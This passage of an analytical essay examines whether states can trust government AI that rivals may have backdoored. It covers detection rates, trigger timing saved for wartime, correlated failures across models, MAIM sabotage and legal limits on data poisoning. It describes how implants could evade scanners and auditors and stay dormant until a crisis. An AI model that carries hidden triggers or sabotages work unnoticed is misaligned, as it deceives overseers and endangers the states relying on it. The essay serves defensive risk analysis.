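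Chinese models also differ from one another. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against the model, although it resisted attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it less well than closed American models did. The assessment covered the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, but none of the tests it describes searched for a hidden trigger, so good results do not rule out a backdoor in GLM-5.2.

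Political slant is easier to trace to the Chinese state. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. In a later CAISI test with different questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Testing only in English would have missed most of the slant. But Beijing imposes its political requirements through published rules, so the slant is open censorship and isn't evidence of a secret operation.

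CAISI is not neutral. Its announcement of the DeepSeek results quoted the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". However, its favourable findings about GLM-5.2 make it harder to dismiss the test results as propaganda.

### What the silence proves

The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that no state has done this, because secret operations sometimes fail or leak. It isn't proof, since a successful operation would leave no public trace. How strong this evidence is depends on how many operations there might have been.

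Suppose that each operation has a 10% chance of becoming public within a few years, independently of the others. The chance that *k* operations all stay secret is then

0.9^*k*

If each operation had a 10% chance of being exposed, one would stay secret 90% of the time, but 20 would all stay secret only about 12% of the time. The 10% figure is invented, and exposures may not be independent, because a single defector could reveal several operations at once. Still, the calculation shows why the lack of exposed operations is evidence against a large campaign of careless attacks, but only weak evidence against one or two careful ones.

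Any such compromise has also had little time to be discovered, because governments have relied heavily on language models for only a few years. Stuxnet stayed hidden for years, and Crypto AG's owners hid their control of the company for half a century.

Even when another government learns of an operation, the public may not. Miller reports that at least four other countries knew about the Crypto operation or received intelligence from it. Swiss intelligence knew from 1993 who owned the company and did not tell its own minister.

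On the other hand, a foreign service may not have needed to plant a backdoor in a model, because it can already steal secrets by attacking ordinary software. A backdoor becomes more attractive when the model has the authority to act, and governments have only recently begun to give models that authority.

If a state has already planted a backdoor, technical examination may not be enough to prove that the state did it. The proof might have to come from a defector or a leaked file, as it did with Crypto AG, and might emerge only long after the model is out of use.

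## How far should possible compromise lower confidence in one's own AI?

A government has to decide whether to rely on its AI without waiting for a defector or a leaked file to reveal a compromise, so it must act on the probability of one. The calculation is simple, but nobody knows the right numbers to put into it.

### What a clean test is worth

Suppose that before any testing there is a probability *p* that a system is compromised. A test flags a share *d* of compromised systems (its detection rate) and wrongly flags a share *f* of sound ones (its false positive rate). If the test finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

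P(compromised | clean result) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [ *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) ]

If *p* = 5% and *f* = 0, then out of 1,000 such systems, 50 would be compromised and 950 sound. A test with an 88% detection rate catches 44 of the 50 and passes the other 6 along with all the sound ones, so a system that passes has a 6 in 956 chance of being compromised, or about 0.6%. With a 50% detection rate, the chance is 25 in 975, or about 2.6%. With a 10% detection rate, it is 45 in 995, or about 4.5%, which is barely below the 5% chance without a test.

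These numbers are illustrative. Microsoft's scanner detected 88% of backdoors, but only ones that produced a fixed sentence, in models Microsoft had built for the purpose. Nobody knows the detection rate for an unfamiliar implant designed by a foreign service. Someone who thinks detection rates of 88% and 10% are equally likely should use the average, 49%, which leaves a probability of compromise of about 2.6%. The true probability may be higher, because a rival can read the published work on detection and choose an implant that existing tests miss.

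In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). If a ministry had put the probability of compromise at 5% before this test, a pass would lower it to about 0.8% and a flag would raise it to about 67%. But when the researchers removed the rows of the summary that related to the backdoor, the reviewing model flagged none of the 47. A ministry therefore can't assume that a detection rate measured on one kind of backdoor holds for another.

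False positives matter more when testers are unsure. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, asked 25 people to judge whether a researcher had sabotaged AI safety experiments. The auditors had the full record of the work, help from AI and 90 minutes for each case. With a cut-off of 30% suspicion, they caught 82% of the sabotaged cases but also flagged 73% of the honest ones. At those rates, a clean verdict lowers a 5% probability of sabotage only to 3.4%. The auditors were examining research rather than model weights, but an agency that relies on expert judgement to clear a model could have the same problem.

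Repeating a test helps only if the second attempt can catch what the first one missed. If two unrelated tests each have a 50% detection rate and both find nothing, a 5% probability of compromise falls to 2.6% and then to 1.3%. If both tests miss the same compromises, the second adds nothing. In the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors who encountered an act of sabotage missed it 74% of the time, and an average of between four and five auditors encountered each act. If their misses had been independent, about a quarter of the acts would have gone undetected, but nearly half did (16 of 33).

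### Why a good peacetime record says little about a crisis

A record of good service is also a test. Its detection rate is the chance that any implant would have shown itself by now. The chance of exposing an accidental fault grows with use. If a system completes a million tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar tasks is below about 3 in a million. But an implant doesn't fail at random. If a rival is saving it for a war, a million peaceful tasks might have only a 2% chance of exposing it, and the clean record would lower the probability of compromise only from 5% to 4.9%.

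The political scientist Robert Axelrod worked out when waiting makes sense. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, considered double agents, cracked codes and other resources that their owner may lose by using them. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, applied the argument to computer attacks. They assume that the attacker knows today's stakes but not next year's, and acts only when the stakes reach a chosen threshold. Persistence, *π*, is the chance that an unused resource will still work a year later. Stealth, *σ*, is the chance that it will still work a year later if the attacker uses it now. If *h* is the chance that a year's stakes reach the threshold, *a* is the average gain when they do, and *w* discounts later gains, the resource is worth

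*V* = *ha* / [ (1 − *wπ*) + *hw*(*π* − *σ*) ]

In their example, the roll of a die sets each year's stakes, *w* is 0.9 and stealth is half of persistence. If persistence is only 0.1, the attacker should act whatever the roll. If persistence is 0.9, the attacker does best to wait for a 3 or higher. Great crises matter far more than ordinary years, so a more realistic die might have faces worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With that die and persistence at 0.9, the attacker does best under the formula to wait for a 16 or a 32.

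If a government keeps a model for years, a backdoor in it could stay usable for a long time, but its first obvious use might expose it. An attacker may therefore save it until the stakes are high. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that defenders should not judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate.

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), reaches a similar conclusion about AI. A backdoor's trigger might be something that occurs only during mobilisation or war, such as a pattern of radio interference, so routine evaluation would never include it. The failure could also look like an ordinary error, which would delay identifying the attacker. Hershkovitz goes too far in calling such implants undetectable in peacetime, because exercises can recreate some wartime conditions and scanners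 have found some backdoors without knowing the trigger. But commanders have the least time to check a strange answer during a crisis. They may also be too sure of themselves then, since Axelrod thought leaders tend to be overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes become large.

Peacetime is still risky under this theory. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, with persistence at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the attacker's best threshold for use from 3 to 1. A slight slant that users would take for an ordinary mistake could therefore be worth using every day. Axelrod also noted that a rival expecting a long peace might use a secret resource early to influence the other side's defence investments.

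States also sometimes act early when they would gain more by waiting. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved the threat for a more important dispute.

### When many systems fail together

A military that runs several AI systems may hope that the others will keep working if a rival activates an implant in one of them. If ten systems fail independently, each with probability 5%, the chance that all ten fail is

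0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

or about once in ten trillion cases. Ten copies of one model would all contain the same implant, so they can fail together 5% of the time.

Most real collections of systems fall in between, and even a small shared weakness greatly raises the chance that all of them fail. Suppose each of ten systems still has a 5% chance of failing, but 0.5 percentage points of that come from a cause common to all ten, such as a compromised software library. The chance that all ten fail is then about 0.5%, roughly 50 billion times the figure for independent systems.

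Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. The programs failed together significantly more often than if their faults had been independent.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined the same question with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), programs from different models in that study failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five achieved less than half of the possible gain in reliability.

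Different models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. A cabinet that consulted all three could get the same wrong forecast from each and mistake their agreement for confirmation. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research that found models from different companies also choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. These shared errors make using one model to check another a weaker defence.

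It isn't clear how much of this agreement reflects a shared weakness. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that excess agreement can almost disappear when the analyst changes the baseline for independence or the set of models and questions. A misleading question, for example, may fool models that have little else in common. The experiments also measured only unintended errors. Nobody has measured how often different companies' models would contain the same rival's implants, which would depend partly on whether the companies share data, software or chips.

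Using many different systems raises the chance that at least one is compromised. If each model has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, for ten independent systems, compared with 5% for ten copies of one model. A ministry that mainly fears losing every system at once should mix its suppliers. But if every system has access to the same secrets, a single well-examined model may be safer, because one compromised system is enough to leak them.

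### How much doubt is too much?

Whether a 2.6% chance of compromise is acceptable depends on what the state intends to do with the AI's advice. Suppose that acting on the advice gains *G* if the AI is sound and loses *L* if it is compromised, while holding back gains and loses nothing. If the probability of compromise is *q*, acting is worthwhile on average when

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* > 0,  or  *q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

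If the loss would be twenty times the gain, the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

Doctors have long used a similar rule. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. As *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* explains, a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. The state's rule has the same form, with "the AI is sound" in place of "the patient has the disease".

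The table applies the rule to the earlier cases, assuming a 5% prior and no false positives. The last column gives the highest prior at which the state should still act when the loss is twenty times the gain.

| Detection rate of the test passed | Probability of compromise | Act if *L* = 20*G*? (limit 4.8%) | Act if *L* = 30*G*? (limit 3.2%) | Act if *L* = 100*G*? (limit 1.0%) | Highest acceptable prior if *L* = 20*G* |
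|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5% | No | No | No | 4.8% |
| 10% | 4.5% | Yes | No | No | 5.3% |
| 50% | 2.6% | Yes | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| 88% | 0.6% | Yes | Yes | Yes | 29% |

When the loss is twenty times the gain, the state should not act on an untested system, but it should act on one that has passed a test, even if that test misses nine implants out of ten. When the loss is thirty times the gain, the system needs to pass the test with a 50% detection rate. When the loss is a hundred times the gain, only the best of the three tests is good enough, and even that ratio may be too low for a decision that could start a war.

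This simple use of the rule assumes that the chance of harm does not depend on how much is at stake. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes this case from one where probabilities and outcomes affect each other. An implant is an example of the second case, because a rival would prefer to activate it when the loss would be greatest. Strictly, *q* should be the probability that the system is compromised and the implant acts on this occasion. The same model might therefore be acceptable for writing a routine procurement memo but not for choosing missile targets.

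A state can also reduce *L*, for example by having officers confirm each target from a separate source. If this cuts the possible loss from twenty times the gain to five times, without reducing the gain, the limit rises to 1/6, or about 17%, and even the untested system would pass.

### The guess behind the calculation

The 5% prior is a guess, so the results are no better than that guess. The available evidence does not settle what the prior should be. Banerjee and Aarne, who rate states the most likely attackers, note that even a state has a limited supply of undisclosed software flaws and may not want to use them on a lesser target. But they also cite an experiment in which an AI judge given the exact workings of a poisoning attack still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. Matsuoka shows that each step of an attack is feasible but declines to estimate how common such attacks are.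 The lack of a confirmed public case lowers the estimate somewhat.

A state can partly avoid the dispute over the prior by asking how high it would have to be to change the decision. With an 88% detection rate and a loss of twenty times the gain, the state should act if the prior is below 29%, so officials who put it at 2% and 20% can agree on what to do. With a 10% detection rate, the decision may depend on whether the prior is 4% or 6%, and nobody can measure it that precisely. Better tests make the dispute matter less, but only if the state knows how well they work against the kind of implant it fears.

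### Jet engines and short-lived models

The rule doesn't forbid a state from relying on complex technology, as one might object, because it doesn't require proof that a system is free of tampering. No one could give that proof for a jet engine or a telephone network. When the possible loss equals the gain, the limit is 50%, and much office work is closer to that case than to a missile strike. Axelrod cites the sociologist Erving Goffman's remark that nothing may seem worth trusting once the stakes are high enough, and replies that even then "something has to be trusted". A state that gives up its AI will rely on human analysts or older software, which a rival can also compromise, so it should compare the risks of those alternatives with the risks of the AI.

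AI needs more caution than aircraft engines do. Engines usually fail through wear or faulty parts, which long testing tends to reveal, and engines in different aircraft rarely fail at the same time. But an implant in an AI model could stay inactive throughout testing and then act in every copy at once.

Governments also replace AI models much more often than aircraft, and a replacement may remove an implant before a rival uses it. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, replacement lowers persistence. Cutting persistence from 0.9 to 0.1 in their die example reduces the value of the attacker's resource from 6.5 to 3.7, but also lowers the best threshold for using it from 3 to 1. Frequent replacement could therefore reduce the danger in a great crisis while encouraging smaller attacks in peacetime, which defenders might detect.

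Replacing a model does not eliminate the risk of compromise. The new model may contain an implant of its own, and its developer may have trained it on the same poisoned web pages. Any implant in a plug-in, memory store or chip would also remain. The agency must then test the new model from the beginning, because the old model's results do not apply to it.

### Assuming some poisoning

INSS considers perfect trust in data an impractical aim and recommends that agencies assume some poisoning will occur. It says they should be able to trace their data to its source and judge how far to rely on it, and should have a plan for when it turns out to be unreliable. INSS also wants war games that test how analysts and decision-makers behave when an AI's answers are plausible but unreliable.

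This advice to prepare is sensible, although the evidence in the memorandum doesn't show that anyone has hidden a backdoor in a government's AI. The advice doesn't depend on the memorandum's four main cases, which are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users openly taught to write racist messages in 2016; a laboratory study of altered data for prescribing the drug warfarin; the Pravda network, which has produced a visible slant; and the weaknesses that researchers demonstrated in Wikipedia and LAION. Two Israeli government security bodies, which have a professional interest in the threat, supported the research project.

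Assuming some poisoning does not mean treating every system as compromised. Take the Department of Veterans Affairs, with its 367 AI systems. If each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be

1 − 0.99³⁶⁷ ≈ 97.5%

The department could then be nearly certain that at least one of its systems was compromised and still be right to use any particular system for ordinary work. It would need a recovery plan for the whole organisation and a separate judgement about each system, based on the harm that system could do.

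Too much doubt is also dangerous. Hershkovitz argues that if commanders can't tell whether an AI's recommendations reflect reality or a rival's manipulation, operations slow down and the rival gains the initiative. A rival might create this doubt without tampering with the system. Suppose a system has passed a test with a 50% detection rate, and the possible loss is twenty times the gain. A false rumour that raises the prior from 5% to 10% would raise the probability of compromise from 2.6% to 5.3%, just above the 4.8% limit, and the state would stop acting on the advice of a system that may be sound. Agencies should therefore decide before a crisis what evidence would justify withdrawing a system and what they would use in its place.

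## Should a state that looks far ahead act on its lead?

A government that thinks its AI is far ahead may want to use it for more than intelligence and targeting. It could threaten a rival with weapons that only its AI can design or run, or decide which other countries get advanced AI. President Trump insists that the United States is leading "China, and all others" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). It would be very dangerous for a government to discover during a confrontation with a nuclear-armed rival that its lead was smaller than it believed.

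### From hidden compromise to restraint

The argument for holding back has four steps:

1. A state believes that its AI gives it a decisive advantage.
2. The belief rests on AI systems that a rival had reason to tamper with.
3. The tampering would show only when the state used its advantage.
4. The state should therefore hesitate to coerce or exclude others on the strength of it.

A state can wrongly believe it has a decisive advantage even if nobody has tampered with its systems. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong by a wide margin. The state's lead may also be too small to be decisive. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2022–2025, and thought China could very likely steal an American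 model if it wanted one.

States have a record of rigging one another's equipment, which is strong evidence of a motive to tamper, but no public case shows that anyone has done it to a leading AI model. Tampering might show only when the model is in use, but this isn't certain, because a scan or an exercise might expose an implant first.

Rendall and colleagues make part of this argument. They warn that secret cyberattacks could leave a state compromised without its knowledge as it enters a confrontation, and that both sides might then go to war expecting to win. They are writing about cyberattacks in general, so applying the point to implants in the AI that supposedly gives a state its lead is an inference, as is the conclusion that the state should hold back for this reason. Rendall and colleagues do oppose a race to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental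 work), but mainly because a state might lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI.

A further danger, also an inference, is that a single compromise could exaggerate a state's strength before a conflict and reduce it once the conflict begins. This could happen if the state used AI to estimate who would win and an implant affected that estimate too.

### Why a secret implant does not deter

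Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) explain in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* why a rival that had planted an implant probably wouldn't reveal it and demand concessions. Their paper is about hacking the systems that control nuclear weapons, but the problem is the same for AI.

The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because seeing a missile does not help anyone stop it. But an attacker who describes a hack in enough detail to be believed also gives the victim enough detail to repair it, and a vaguer threat sounds like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay write that "secret capabilities cannot deter". To prove that a model contained a backdoor, a rival might have to demonstrate the trigger, and defenders who know the trigger have been able to remove most backdoors in experiments. The defenders could also switch the model off.

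Gartzke and Lindsay draw on bargaining models of war, in which states fight because they disagree about who would win. A small example shows how an implant causes such a disagreement. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, and war would cost each of them *c*. The leading state thinks it would win with probability *p*, while its rival puts the leader's chance at *r*. The leader will accept no less than *p* − *c*, and the rival will concede no more than *r* + *c*, so they can settle only if

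*p* − *r* ≤ 2*c*

Let *c* be 0.1, and suppose the leader's AI gives it a 90% chance of winning. If both sides know this, the leader wants at least 0.8 and the rival will concede up to 1, so a deal is possible. Now suppose the rival has secretly planted an implant that cuts the leader's chance to 40%. The leader still wants at least 0.8, but the rival will concede only up to 0.5, so no deal is possible.

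If the rival proved that the implant existed and the leader couldn't remove it, the two states could settle somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. But if the leader did remove it, the rival could again keep at most 0.2. The rival expects to get 0.5 by fighting (a 60% chance of winning, less the cost), so it says nothing and the war goes ahead. These numbers are invented, but the rival's reason for silence doesn't depend on their exact values.

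Gartzke and Lindsay set out what could happen in a crisis, depending on whether the compromise is real and what the target knows:

| What the target detects | No real compromise | Real compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| A compromise it cannot fix | The rival can bluff, or the target may strike first | The rival can coerce, or the target may strike first |
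| A compromise it believes it has fixed | Hostility may spiral | Hostility may spiral |

Revealing an implant usually ends its use as a threat, because the victim can then remove it. But some implants, such as those buried in hardware, may take too long to remove during a crisis, so the attacker could reveal one and demand a quick concession. A backdoor from poisoned pretraining data could be similar if every saved version of the model contained it. The victim could still go back on any concession once it had a clean system.

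Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about a strong state hacking a weak one, such as the United States hacking North Korea, because the weaker state may risk war without knowing that its weapons won't work. With AI, the danger could instead come from a weak state hacking a strong one, because the state with the most advanced AI may have given it the most authority and so have the most to lose from a rival's implant.

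### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known theory of how states will respond to a rival's lead in AI is that they will sabotage the rival's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals because it can dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. They therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it is finished, and a state that foresees this has less reason to try.

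Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures. Rivals begin with spying and move on to secret sabotage, in which insiders tamper with weights, training data or chip factories. Next come open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, then missile strikes on the data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think this is already roughly the situation between the great powers. They recommend that states keep it stable by explaining the ladder to one another, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection.

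If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, a rival's motive to tamper is strongest just when a state's lead begins to look decisive. A leading state that has noticed no sabotage might therefore wonder whether its rivals have left it alone. However, the secret sabotage they describe is mostly meant to make a new model perform disappointingly. The state would see the poor results, so it would have no apparent lead to tempt it into a confrontation. An implant that left performance intact might create that temptation.

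Secrecy is also a problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge". A government could announce that it was willing and able to sabotage AI projects without revealing any particular implant, and Gartzke and Lindsay accept that a reputation for skilled hacking may discourage some challenges. But the target would still not know whether its own systems were compromised, and the government could not prove that they were without revealing the implant.

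### Can states see and stop each other's projects?

Critics doubt that a state could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and attack what was only a national cloud-computing project. Or it might miss a better algorithm, which would not show up in satellite images. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. States that expected sabotage would also have reason to hide their progress.

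A second group of objections concerns whether sabotage would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that it would usually only cause delay, because developers watch training closely and can go back to the last good version. In the war games its author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. This objection is convincing for sabotage that developers notice, but they have no reason to go back to an earlier version if they don't know anything is wrong.

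Missile strikes would be harder to overlook than secret sabotage, but threats to launch them might be less credible. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better AI-driven monitoring could make secret sabotage impractical, and deterrence would then depend on missile threats alone.

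Security is another difficulty. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a balance based on sabotage requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to see inside and interfere. A state that accepted this arrangement would have less reason to trust its own AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that MAIM prevents a project from succeeding rather than punishing a state afterwards, so it matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur. This answers that objection well. They also expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They say poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That may be true, but it doesn't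 solve the visibility problem, and the inspections they propose need the cooperation of the state under suspicion.

Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vague threats. American generals have suggested that a severe cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how severe it would have to be. Gartzke and Lindsay, by contrast, write that "Ambiguity does not deter". The two positions can be reconciled because the uncertainty differs. Rivals know that American nuclear weapons exist and work and are unsure only when the president would use them, whereas the target of a secret implant doesn't know whether there is a weapon at all.

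### Doubt as a weapon

Some military writers see the target's uncertainty as an advantage. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, urges the United States to poison the data behind rivals' military AI. Conti expects a rival's loss of trust in its AI to be useful in itself because it "can induce hesitation" and push the rival back to slower human decisions. The article is a personal opinion, not US policy, but Chinese and Russian officers can read it. Conti also warns that the United States is especially exposed to data poisoning because it uses so much open, commercial and foreign data.

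Conti's two aims conflict, because an operation cannot weaken a rival's trust unless the rival suspects it, and that suspicion will prompt the rival to look for the poison. If a state only wants to make a rival hesitate, spreading a rumour of poisoning would work better than carrying it out.

A serious objection to restraint is that a state that held back at every suspicion would be easy to manipulate, since a rival could simply spread rumours of an implant. The state can defend itself by asking how much more likely the rumour would be if the implant were real. If the rival would spread the same story either way, the story should not change the state's estimate of the probability of compromise. A rival with a working implant may prefer to keep quiet, so an unsupported boast is poor evidence that one exists. A demonstrated trigger, a defector's documents or a failed scan would be stronger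 evidence.

Doubt doesn't always make leaders cautious. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study of war games about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, found that leaders overconfident in their own hacking tools planned more aggressive attacks on the other side's weapons. To a lesser extent, being vulnerable to such attacks encouraged leaders to hand launch authority to subordinates in advance or to automate it. A government that feared for its AI in a crisis might likewise rush to use it before it failed.

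### What the law says about data poisoning

Law gives a leading state little assurance that its rivals have not tampered with its data. Conti argues that data poisoning by the United States could qualify as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which would require a formal decision by the president and notice to Congress. Conti recommends following the principles of the law of war even in peacetime, for example by poisoning a model that identifies military vehicles and avoiding civilian systems.

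That separation could be hard to maintain. Samuel White notes in Articles of War (January 2026) that civilian and military systems often share data, so poisoned data meant for a targeting system might also reach a hospital or an aid agency. During an armed conflict, the usual rules on protecting civilians apply, and a poisoning operation may count as an attack if it could reasonably be expected to injure people. But if a state poisons the data in peacetime, the law of war does not cover that act, even if it causes harm later. Human rights law may restrict some operations, but it does not cover much of the interference with foreign military systems.

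White suggests filling the gap with the Martens Clause, a provision in treaties on the law of war that applies basic principles of humanity where no specific rule exists. This would give states a reason for restraint, but it would not help identify the culprit. White also accepts that most lawyers confine the clause to armed conflict and that it supplies no detailed rules.

Hendrycks and Khoja go further in defending sabotage. They say states could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, which would make a threat to sabotage it a form of self-defence. They expect international norms to move this way. A state that accepted their view would find it harder to object when rivals tampered with its most advanced AI.

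### The case for an agreement

If a state cannot be sure of its lead, it may do better to agree on limits with its rivals. An agreement not to build superintelligence, or not to use AI to disarm one another, would still have value if the state's own AI turned out to be unreliable, while a threat based on that AI might have none.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the fullest case for agreement, though not because of hidden compromise. They argue that a race would risk war, loss of control over the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

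Let *s* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*s*, and racing is worth 2*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + *s*. Holding back is better when

10*s* > 1 + *s*,  or  *s* > 1/9

On these figures, a state needs to be only about 11% sure that its rival will show restraint. Katzke and Futerman use the same reasoning to argue that inspections needn't be perfect. But the result depends on their assumption that winning alone is worth much less than mutual restraint, and many supporters of a race believe it is worth more.

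Possible compromise could change the minds of some of those supporters. Suppose winning alone is worth *T*, which is more than the 10 from an agreement, but there is a probability *q* that the state's AI is compromised and the attempt ends in a loss of *L*. An agreement that the rival keeps is better when

*T*(1 − *q*) − *qL* < 10,  or  *q* > (*T* − 10) / (*T* + *L*)

If winning is worth 12 and failure leaves the state with nothing, a 17% chance of compromise is enough to favour the agreement. If winning is worth 100, the chance must reach 90%. If winning is worth 100 but failure also means a nuclear war with a loss of 1,000, the required chance falls to about 8%. Hidden compromise is therefore a strong reason for agreement when the alternative is to threaten a nuclear power, but a weak one for a state that sees little danger in failure and a very large gain from success.

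States would have to check compliance with an agreement, and this too could depend on AI. Katzke and Futerman rely mainly on satellites that can detect large data centres, along with outside auditors and whistleblowers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied, which would protect the rival's secrets. But a compromised inspector could approve a violation, so a state with doubts about its AI should not rely on AI inspectors alone.

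Katzke and Futerman thought in 2024 that a superintelligence project would be clearly distinguishable from civilian AI, though they acknowledged that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder. The distinction looks less certain now that the leading laboratories use the same general models for research, coding and office work.

### What a state might lose by waiting

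The strongest reason to act quickly is that a real lead may not last. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff. If *π* is the chance that a first strike succeeds, *D* the damage if it fails and *I* the cost of trying, a nuclear power should strike only if the prize is worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

When the enemy can certainly retaliate, *π* is close to zero and *V* becomes very large, so both sides wait and survive. The paper argues that waiting would not be safe in a race to human-level AI, because the winner would dominate completely and the loser could not retaliate.

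By the same formula, the risk of hidden compromise can raise the prize a state would need to justify using its lead against a nuclear power. If *D* is 100, *I* is 1 and the chance of success is 90%, the prize must be worth more than about 12. A 20% chance that an implant would ruin the attempt lowers the chance of success to 72% and raises that threshold to about 40. An implant in effect gives the state that has fallen behind a second strike, which weakens the paper's claim that the loser has no way to respond. But because the implant is secret, the leader doesn't take it into account and may attack anyway.

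A state can also keep improving its AI without staking a war on it. It can use its lead for defence and for work where mistakes do little harm, which answers most of the objection about lost time. That objection is much stronger against an agreement that halts development, particularly if a rival might cheat. Some researchers at RAND are less worried about coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making a country resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough, without slowing American progress. RAND has also suggested that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it handled the risks better. Resilience is useful whether or not the state's own AI contains an implant.

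The rival's AI could be compromised too, which would make the rival less dangerous in some respects but wouldn't fix the leading state's own systems. A crisis could be worse if both sides' AI failed than if only one side's did, because neither government would have reliable information about what the other was doing.

The rival may not know whether its backdoor still works. Later training may have erased it, or the leader may have replaced the model, and the rival often cannot check without risking discovery. A careful rival would not go to war relying on such a backdoor. But in the bargaining example, a deal fails because of what each side believes about its chances. If the rival wrongly believes that its backdoor still works, the leader demands 0.8 and the rival offers 0.5, as before. The two sides would then go to war, and the leader's AI would work as promised. If the rival had judged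 the leader's strength accurately, there would have been no war.

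## What would justify more confidence?

A state would be less likely to misjudge its lead if it had good reasons to trust its own AI. It can block some routes of attack and make tampering easier to detect at each stage of building a model, though it cannot prove that a system is free of implants.

### Checking the training data

A developer can filter poisoned text out of the data before training, but the filter has to be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose 250 documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor, and the filter catches a share *t* of poisoned documents. To get 250 through, an attacker must submit about

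250 / (1 − *t*)

documents. That is 25,000 if the filter catches 99% of them and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%. Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Even with the better filter, the attacker's text would need to make up only 0.00029% of the total. They assume that 250 documents would work on a model that large, which nobody has shown.

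Filters also discard good text. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of that training set would throw away a trillion tokens, and Banerjee and Aarne expect even fairly good filters to make a model less capable.

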